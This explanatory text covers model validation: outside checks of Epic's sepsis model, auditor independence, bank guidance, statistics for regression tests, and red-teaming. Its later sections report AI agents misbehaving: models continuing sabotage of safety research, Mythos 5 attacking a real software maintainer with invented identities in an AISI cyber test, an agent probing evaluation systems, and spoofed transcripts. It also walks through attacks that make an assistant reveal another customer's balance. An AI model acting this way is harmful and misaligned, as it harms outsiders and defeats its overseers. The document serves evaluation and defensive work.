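A gap between a developer's results and an outsider's may have causes other than bias, though it is often taken as a sign of bias. Epic sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reported that the first version had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

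Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found a much lower score of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three outside studies and reported a similar score of 0.65.

Epic had an obvious stake in the result, but in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the outside researchers said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis after a doctor had already suspected it and ordered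 treatment.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| Version | Epic's own result | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
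| 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in 2021; 0.65–0.84 across four health systems in 2026 |
| 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across the same four health systems |

Epic had as much to gain from a good result for the second version as for the first, but this time its figures held up. Epic's interest in a good result therefore can't alone explain the gap for the first version. Differences between hospitals were also large. On one health system's patients, even the first version scored slightly above Epic's range.

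Outsiders still made an important contribution by asking questions that mattered to hospitals and could not be answered from an AUROC. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients that the second version flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

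The outside test was not fully independent in its methods, because Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They reported the exclusion and warned that such patients would get no reliable prediction. A less careful evaluator might have adopted the rule without counting the patients it excluded.

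Despite the outside results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the first critical study.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The ideal way to learn whether different terms of employment make evaluators more honest is to assign the terms at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

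The researchers and the state's pollution regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

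Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeated measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they were more truthful under the new terms. This suggests that they already had the necessary skill and that the old terms had corrupted them. Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

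The experiment is strong evidence that evaluators respond to their terms of employment, but it tested the four changes together, so a lender can't learn from it whether a central fund would work without repeated measurements, or whether random assignment matters if the fee is fixed.

Repeated measurement probably carries over best to AI. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same frozen model. If it checked one job in five, an evaluator who falsified ten jobs would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked. This would expose invented scores and careless marking. It would help less against an evaluator who honestly ran a set of easy questions, because the second team would get the same high score. Whether a model is "safe enough for customers" can't be measured directly, as a smokestack's emissions can, so someone must also review the choice of tests.

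Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The effect on emissions also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst plants. Similarly, an honest report about an AI model may change nothing if the developer is free to ignore it.

### What separation costs

The Space Shuttle program shows how an independent evaluator can be ignored. NASA hired an outside contractor to check the shuttle's flight software. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, NASA expanded the contract but acted on only six of the contractor's 219 recommendations. NASA then planned to end the contract, saying the problems the contractor found were either insignificant or ones NASA's own checks would have caught.

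NASA may have been right, since an outsider who doesn't know a system well can raise many objections of little value. But an organisation that disliked criticism would probably say the same thing, and we can't tell from the number of recommendations which explanation applies. NASA's present review program is at least funded by a directorate outside the projects it reviews, although projects may also pay for services directly.

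Distance from developers also delays validators' findings. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that independent reviewers found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. But the further the reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the later their findings arrived. A fault costs more to fix if a validator reports it after the lender has trained its staff to use an assistant than if she mentions it in a design meeting.

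The trade-off between knowledge and candour is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model has 100 faults. An insider who knows the system finds 80 of them but, under pressure, reports only 60. An outsider finds 60 and reports them all. Neither is better overall, and which one the lender should prefer depends on which faults the insider leaves out. If the lender uses both, and the outsider is just as likely to find a fault that the insider didn't report as any other, together they report

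$$60 + 0.6 \times 40 = 84$$

faults. The real gain would be smaller if both miss the same difficult ones. Still, it is a reason to combine the two, as NASA did when it used the outside contractor alongside the development companies' internal reviewers.

### The American guidance of 2000, 2011 and 2026

American supervisors have never required complete separation. In *Risk Modeling* (2000), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for validators who were "as independent as possible" from a model's builders. Its press release (OCC, 2000) called for independence "when feasible". Large banks were not to use a model until an independent unit or outside reviewer had documented its tests and approved the model, and internal audit was to check that nobody bypassed this step. At small banks without the staff for an independent review, senior managers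 were to approve the important models.

The OCC also warned that developers with bad motives could hide trading losses or a breach of a risk limit by modestly changing a model's assumptions, and that senior managers would probably not notice. It therefore recommended independent review of every change. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 supported the warning, since they followed a model change that cut reported risk when the traders were over their limit.

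The 2011 text replaced "feasible" with "a degree of independence". The OCC had focused on how much separation a bank could manage, whereas the FDIC was concerned with what the separation achieved. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies dropped the general rule that validators should have no stake in the outcome of the validation, and treated the rigour of the review as more important than how the bank was organised.

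There is a good case for the 2026 position. JPMorgan's separate Model Review Group approved the faulty model anyway. The bank studies suggest that a whole company can share a bias, which a new reporting line inside the company would only partly remove. Strict separation can also leave validation to people who don't understand the model, particularly at a bank with few specialists. If a lender uses a scorecard only to decide which customers receive a leaflet, a careful review by a colleague from another project is probably enough.

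One objection to judging validation by its rigour is that rigour is much harder to observe than structure. A supervisor can see from an organisation chart that a validator reports to the head of lending, but would have to repeat some of the validator's work to see that the validator stopped looking too early. A biased review can be long, technical and well documented. In Gujarat, the false readings looked like ordinary audit results until someone measured again. Someone also has to judge the rigour, and inside a bank that may be a manager who wants the model in use.

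The 2026 position is therefore reasonable where a bank measures the rigour of validation directly, for example by planting faults in a copy of a model or having a second team repeat a sample of tests. Where a bank doesn't, separation is a crude safeguard, but it is better than relying on how rigorous the report looks. Separation matters most for models whose errors would profit the bank and take years to show, such as the models that determine how much capital it must hold.

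### Independence for outside evaluators of AI

Standards for outside evaluators of AI models are recent. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

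The IEEE definitions help show what such a standard has to cover. The vendor of the lender's language model might hire an evaluator to test it before release. She is technically independent if she uses her own questions and scorer, but she has little managerial independence if the vendor decides which risks she examines, gives her five days and approves her report before anyone else reads it. A contract can fix most of this by letting her choose the tests and send her findings to the vendor and an outside party on the same day. She may have to hold back findings that would help an attacker until the flaw is repaired, but the contract can set a deadline so that the vendor can't delay their release indefinitely.

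An evaluator who refuses the vendor's fee still depends on the vendor for access to the model, often before its public release, and the vendor can deny her access next time. An unpaid evaluator whose reputation rests on early access may be as reluctant to offend the vendor as a paid one. Publishing the reasons whenever a vendor replaces an evaluator would make it harder for the vendor to punish a critical report quietly. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better, as long as someone other than the vendor decided who held it.

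The lenders that buy the model could also pay for the testing. If 20 of them split a $400,000 evaluation equally, each would pay $20,000, and a body they ran jointly could choose the evaluator and renew or end her contract. This would be similar to the central fund in Gujarat. Many of the lenders would already be using the model and might not welcome a reason to stop. But they would bear some of the losses from a bad model, so they would have a better reason than the vendor to want an accurate result.

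## Regression tests: checking that a new version has not got worse

A validator approves one version of a model, but most models soon change. Developers correct faults, a vendor replaces the underlying language model, or someone rewrites the assistant's instructions. Repeating the whole validation each time would cost too much, so validators use a regression test, in which they run a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and look for anything that has got worse.

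### Regression tests, benchmarks and first validations

Validators first assess whether a model suits its purpose. In a regression test, they assume the old version is acceptable and look only at what changed, so any gap in the first validation persists. If nobody checked the lender's assistant on joint accounts, a regression set built from the original cases will miss faults with joint accounts in every later version. Which cases changed matters more in a regression test than the total score, which is mostly what people look at when they compare models on a benchmark.

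Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which an agent should often fail at first, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, the test can move to the regression set, where a failure is a clear sign that something broke.

However, a test set containing only cases that the old version passed can mislead. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 cases. It passes about 80 of them, and the developers keep those 80. If they run the same model on them again, it will pass about 64, so it seems to have got worse on 16 cases although nothing changed. Validators can avoid this by rerunning both versions instead of relying on the old version's past results.

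### The steps of a regression test

A validator at the lender might test a new version of the assistant as follows:

1. She chooses cases that cover the main tasks, the most damaging errors and the failures that customers or staff have already reported.
2. She fixes the expected result or the scoring rule.
3. She runs both versions with the same settings, documents, tools and scorer, except for whatever the developers meant to change.
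4. She compares the results case by case.
5. She reads the outputs for every case that got worse and looks for the cause.
6. She recommends releasing the new version, repairing it or keeping the old one.

The scorecard's expected result is a number, but the assistant can word a correct answer in many ways. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends checking the assistant's answers for broken constraints, such as factual errors or leaks of private data, rather than for identical text.

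Each run should start from a clean state. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. The validator can't rerun an old version that the vendor has withdrawn, so the lender should save that version's outputs while it is still available and rescore them with the current scorer.

The investigation matters because a scoring error can make a case fail. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected such errors and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

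### A worked example

Suppose the validator runs 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 905.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 45 | 55 |

The new version fixes 45 failures and introduces 40. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call a newly introduced failure a "negative flip" and measure its rate among the cases the old version got right. Here the rate is 40/900, or 4.4%, even though the total score rose.

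To see whether the rise could be luck, the validator can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the 85 cases on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ new failures and $c$ fixes, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-45)^2}{85} = \frac{25}{85} \approx 0.29.$$

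This gives a p-value of about 0.59. Two equally accurate versions would produce a gap at least this large about 59% of the time, so the five extra correct answers are no evidence of an improvement.

Pairing the cases makes the comparison more precise because both versions faced the same easy and hard questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.92 percentage points with pairing, but the validator would calculate 1.33 if she treated the scores as coming from separate samples.

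The p-value is not a reason to dismiss any of the 40 new failures. McNemar's test compares the number of new failures with the number of fixes, and doesn't test whether any particular failure is real. A version that broke 100 cases and fixed 100 others would have a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1, but a customer who now gets the wrong overdraft fee isn't helped when the assistant answers someone else's question correctly. The result also doesn't show that the versions are equally accurate, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.3.

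Detecting a small loss takes many cases. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which detects only deterioration. With the paper's formula, 1,000 cases of this kind give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2.3 points. The lender would need about 21,000 cases for the same chance of detecting a loss of half a point.

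### Severity, critical cases and topics

The 40 new failures may be more serious than the 45 the new version fixed. Suppose the validator weights minor errors at 1, serious errors (such as a wrong fee) at 5, and critical errors (such as revealing another customer's balance) at 25.

| Severity | Weight | New failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 28 | 40 |
| Serious | 5 | 10 | 5 |
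| Critical | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| **Number of cases** | | **40** | **45** |
| **Weighted total** | | **128** | **65** |

By this measure the new version is clearly worse. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the conclusion would hold even if critical errors had a weight of 5 instead of 25, because the new failures would still total 88.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) extends the idea to models whose answers vary. If a model gives response $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that response has loss $C_i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i C_i$. An assistant that reveals a balance in one run out of ten would have an expected loss of 2.5 on that case, although most single runs would look fine.

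Even with weights, minor improvements can offset a critical failure. If a critical failure has a weight of 25, fixing 50 clumsy answers offsets revealing two customers' balances, which few lenders would accept. The lender should set a separate limit for critical cases, such as allowing no new failures. The two critical failures would then block the release whatever the weighted total.

A total can also hide a loss in one topic. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that the language model Qwen 3 did better than the older Qwen 2.5 in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law. But checking many topics raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose mortgage questions account for 12 of the lender's new failures and only two of its fixes. The chance of a split at least that bad arising by luck is 0.6% in one topic, but about 6% in at least one of ten similar topics. Kübler and colleagues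 account for this by comparing the worst topic's result with simulations of how bad the worst topic would look if nothing had changed.

### Answers that vary from run to run

In ordinary software, a failed test case normally means a fault. *CASPER* (2026) points out that this does not hold in regression tests for language models, partly because the models' answers vary. They can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Rounding errors differ with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing, and a tiny difference can change a word.

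Kübler and colleagues measured this on about 25,000 benchmark questions, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They also tested compressed versions, which run faster because they store numbers less precisely.

| What changed | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Type of processor | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
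| 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit memory of earlier text | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of scores, but only one lost accuracy, so the number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model has got worse overall. Kübler and colleagues also report that they can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from one larger model, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 on three tests. They raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so their false-alarm rate could in theory reach 15%.

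McNemar's test treats each result as fixed, so it can't show how much a second run would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) repeated many of its runs for this reason. The lender's validator could run each version five times on every case and compare the success rates. To test the average difference, she can randomly swap the two versions' rates within each case, thousands of times, and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

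Cacioli ran each model ten times on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Qwen 3 was only 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall, because it did better on 306 questions but worse on 254. In a similar comparison of two Llama models, comparing single runs missed 42% of the changes that repeated runs found, and 25% of the changes it flagged were unreliable.

Cacioli used a lenient threshold, counting a difference of two right answers in ten as a reliable change. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, luck alone produces a difference that large about half the time. The single runs also used a different temperature. The Llama percentages are therefore rough, but luck cannot explain most of the Qwen result, where the number of right answers on a typical changed question moved by nine out of ten.

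Agents vary more, because an early difference affects every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software problems. An unchanged agent's total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs, depending on the agent and its settings. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 word fragments. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second solved the problem.

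Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, it takes nine runs of each version to detect a two-point change and 36 to detect a one-point change. Those runs reduce the noise on the same 500 problems but do not make the problems more representative of an agent's real work.

A stable overall score can also hide cases where the result changes from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. For a customer assistant, consistency matters more than the average. If it has a 90% chance of handling a request correctly, it will get five such requests in a row right only 59% of the time. Critical cases need the most repetition, since it takes 29 runs to have a 95%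 chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

### The cost of repeated runs

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is about right if the validator already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If she has to measure both versions, each needs more than 200 runs per scenario. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents. Simple agents cost far less. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

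A validator can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. In a sequential test, she starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each run. To check whether the success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, she multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9 after a success and by 0.2/0.1 after a failure. If she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall, she reports a fall when the ratio reaches 18 and no fall when it drops to 0.105. Five failures in a row are enough to report a fall, and 20 successes in a row are enough to report no fall. If the money runs out first, Bhardwaj calls the result inconclusive, which is better than counting a short test as a pass. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

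Another way to save money is to drop cases whose results hardly ever change, since unchanged results add nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never varied. Without those questions, they still caught 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions. The lender could drop routine questions of this kind, but it should keep critical cases that have always passed, because it most needs to know about failures in those.

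Predicting which cases an update will break is much harder. Sheng and Lu tested signals such as the new model's confidence and its disagreement with the old one, and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Developers can rerun a selection of cases likely to break during the day, but someone should run the whole set before a release.

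### Changes that call for a test

A regression test should follow any change that could alter the assistant's answers, including changes to its instructions, search method, documents or tools. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the code worse, and Anthropic reversed it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), the test set had been too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. Anthropic now plans to test every change to these instructions more broadly on each model and to release changes gradually. The changes interacted, which is a reason to test the exact combination that customers will use as well as each change separately.

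Further training can damage skills that the developers weren't working on. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared versions of models that write Python code. Training on other programming languages raised syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. These are worst cases, but a developer who tested only the new skill would have missed them.

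Vendors may also change a model without the lender's involvement. Cacioli cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The lender can ask its vendor for a fixed version, and for enough notice to test the replacement before that version is withdrawn.

### Testing old and new models against real outcomes

Running fixed cases on a revised scorecard shows which borrowers' scores changed, but not whether the new scores are better. The 2011 guidance recommends checking this with "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with what happened. If the adjusted model doesn't forecast better than the original, it probably needs more work, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces it.

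Suppose, as in the earlier back-test, that the scorecard predicted about 100 defaults and 150 borrowers defaulted. A revised scorecard predicted 140 for the same loans, with a 95% range of 118 to 162 if borrowers default independently. Its prediction was closer, but this counts as a test only if the developers finished the revision before those defaults happened. The comparison also leaves out applicants the old scorecard rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

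Requiring a new version to outperform the old one makes sense when the change is meant to improve forecasts. If the change is only meant to make the code faster, the outputs should stay the same, and a regression test can check that without waiting for defaults. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance keeps outcomes analysis but no longer mentions the parallel test.

The assistant has no defaults to compare, but the lender can send the next week's customer questions to both versions and show customers only the old version's answers. Staff can then mark both sets of answers without knowing which version produced them.

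### Open and closed sets

Developers need a regression set they can run every day and read in full. If it is the only set, they will gradually fit the assistant to it, even with honest intentions. The lender therefore needs a second set that developers cannot see.

| | Open set | Closed set |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | Developers | Validators |
| When they run it | After every change | Before a release |
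| What developers see | Every case and output | The verdict, the kinds of failure and any cases that validators disclose |
| Where new cases come from | Faults found in development, customer complaints, disclosed cases | Recent customer questions, successful attacks, new variants of old faults |

Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the cases. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. This is good advice for an open set, but a closed set needs more cases because it has to detect much smaller losses, and those cases should come from people who did not build the assistant.

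Validators sometimes have to show developers a failed case so that the developers can repair the fault. That case then moves to the open set, because a later pass may only mean that the developers fixed the answer to that one question. Suppose the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee for a student account. The validators disclose the question, then write others that ask about the overdraft fee for different accounts and in different words, and keep those closed. If the new version passes them too, the repair probably works more generally.

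If validators disclose and replace 20 of 1,000 cases at each release, a fifth of the set will be new after ten releases. They should choose replacements of the same type and severity and run the old version on them too. Otherwise, a change in the total might reflect easier questions instead of a better assistant.

Retiring a case requires more care than adding one, because deleting failed cases is the easiest way to make a new version pass. It is reasonable to retire a case because the lender has changed the fee, withdrawn the product or found that the expected answer was wrong, but not because the new version failed it. A second validator should approve each removal from the closed set, and the log should record the reason and whether the new version had passed the case.

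## Red-team tests: searching for failures on purpose

A regression set contains only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. To find others, validators run a red-team test, a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model fails or causes harm. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has experts from many fields test a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. The results of automated tests help them decide where to look.

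A red-team test can show that a failure exists but not how often it occurs, because the testers pick the inputs they think are most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts to get the lender's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, and 12 succeed. That 6% success rate depends on her skill as much as on the assistant. Ordinary customers might never trigger the fault, while a fraudster who knew the right wording could trigger it every time. The lender can still act on a single success, since it now knows the assistant can reveal a balance.

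### What a test without failures shows

To learn about ordinary use, the validator can draw $n$ customer questions at random. Suppose the assistant handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

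| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large samples the limit is close to $3/n$, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

The trials have to be independent. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned pilot of an AI validator, the two versions of each of the 12 cases therefore count as one trial. Counting them separately would lower the limit from 22% to 12%, even though the two versions are nearly identical. Similarly, a lender that asks 299 rewordings of one question about overdrafts has learned a lot about that question but little about others.

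### Why the limit fails against an attacker

The limit holds only for future inputs from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one customer question in 100,000 makes the assistant reveal a balance, a random test of 299 questions would miss the fault 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who finds a question that triggers the fault can ask it every day and share it with others.

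Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. A failure rate that the lender could tolerate among honest customers may therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who spends an evening trying.

UK AISI's results from April 2026 show how much the choice of test situation matters. It tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of a model doing so unprompted. It also tested whether the models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A validator who saw only the first results might have concluded that none of the models would take part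 in sabotage.

### Planning the search

A red team starts with a list of threats. For the customer assistant, these might include revealing someone's balance, promising an unapproved loan, or moving money without authority. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises testers to work out how an AI agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Developers know the system well enough to help with the list, but they tend to think of the harms they have already guarded against, so someone else should write part of it. The team also needs time to look for failures that the list doesn't cover.

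The lender then has to decide what the team may access. A written scope should name the systems and accounts in the test, the people who can stop it, and the events that require them to stop it. The team can work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and no connection to real payments. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to keep an agent within bounds.

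The access a lender gives testers depends on what it wants to learn. If they have only the chat window, they find out what an outsider could do to the whole product. If they can also read the model's instructions and switch off the filters, they find out what the model would do when a filter fails. The lender needs both tests because a good filter can hide the model's flaws until someone gets past it.

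A team of language model specialists could easily miss a reply that breaks lending law. The lender should add a loan officer, a fraud investigator and someone who deals with confused or angry customers to the team. It can also add AI agents, which can try far more inputs than people can, but agents from the same model family as the assistant may overlook the same faults.

Time limits affect the result more than testers usually acknowledge in their reports. If a team has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness on any given day, it has a 23% chance in a week of five working days and a 64% chance in four weeks. Tests by AI agents are limited by computing power in the same way, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes research showing that a higher cap changes an agent's measured capability. The report should therefore give the time and computing power used. It should also date each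 finding, because a team that was still finding new failures on the last day probably stopped too early.

### Logs and severity

The log should contain every input, output, tool call and setting, including those from failed attempts. Evaluators can then search old logs for problems that nobody knew about when the tests were run. After an incident in July 2026, UK AISI reviewed about 40,000 records of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Automated searches of this kind miss things. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples that people had found and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

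An agent under test must not be able to change the log. In August 2026, METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An investigator who trusted all of them would have described events that did not happen.

Severity should depend on the harm a failure could do, how easily someone could repeat it and how much skill that would take, not on whether harm occurred during the test. If the assistant prepares an unauthorised payment and a clerk happens to notice, the failure is as serious as if no one had noticed.

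### Repairs that pass the re-test

After a red-team test, the developers receive a list of failures and have a strong incentive to fix only those. Suppose the testers report eight requests that make the assistant reveal another customer's balance. The developers add an instruction to refuse such requests, and none of the eight now reveals a balance. A second tester then writes 40 new requests that exploit the same weakness and runs them on the assistant with and without the added instruction.

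| | Old version reveals a balance | Repaired version reveals a balance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 reported requests | 8 | 0 |
| 40 new requests | 16 | 14 |

The repair worked on all of the reported requests but hardly at all on the new ones. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The developers saw eight examples, formed an idea of what they had in common, and fixed that. The person who made the repair would probably write new tests from the same idea, so someone else should do the re-test.

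Ahmadi Achachlouei's test software has a real fault of this kind. Wording in an early version of its case files hinted at the answers, so later versions check the files for such wording. Three hints phrased differently still passed every check. Ahmadi Achachlouei concludes that checking against a list of forbidden words can't prove the files are free of hints, and that an independent reviewer has to read them.

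Some repairs remove the weakness itself. If the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's account, no wording will make it reveal another customer's balance. Such repairs are usually easier to verify than a new instruction, because the tester can check the permissions directly. They aren't always possible, since an assistant that can't see any account can't answer many questions.

A re-test also needs ordinary requests, because a repair may stop the assistant from telling customers their own balances. The tester's new requests can go into the closed regression set. Even if the repaired version had passed all 40, the upper limit on its failure rate under the formula would have been 7%. That limit would have applied only to requests of the kind she wrote, and only if they were independent.

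### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI found that one of its own tests had needed tighter limits. The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. To see the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed access to the open internet.

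In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

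In its explanation, AISI lists several mistakes it made. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its scope, although agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not promptly reconsidered a decision about internet access that it had made for weaker models. It also had a warning, because on 21 July it had published an account of an agent that, when given an unsolvable test, used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

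Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). That figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the task was hard, sometimes misconfigured, and ran without the usual filters. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

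Clearer instructions alone would probably not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when it answered a direct question by saying that the attack would harm a real person. When the summary also included an explicit order not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. A model might take such an order more seriously if it came from the user or the system's instructions, as orders normally do. But the result supports the view in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

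UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs before resuming most of the work around the start of October.

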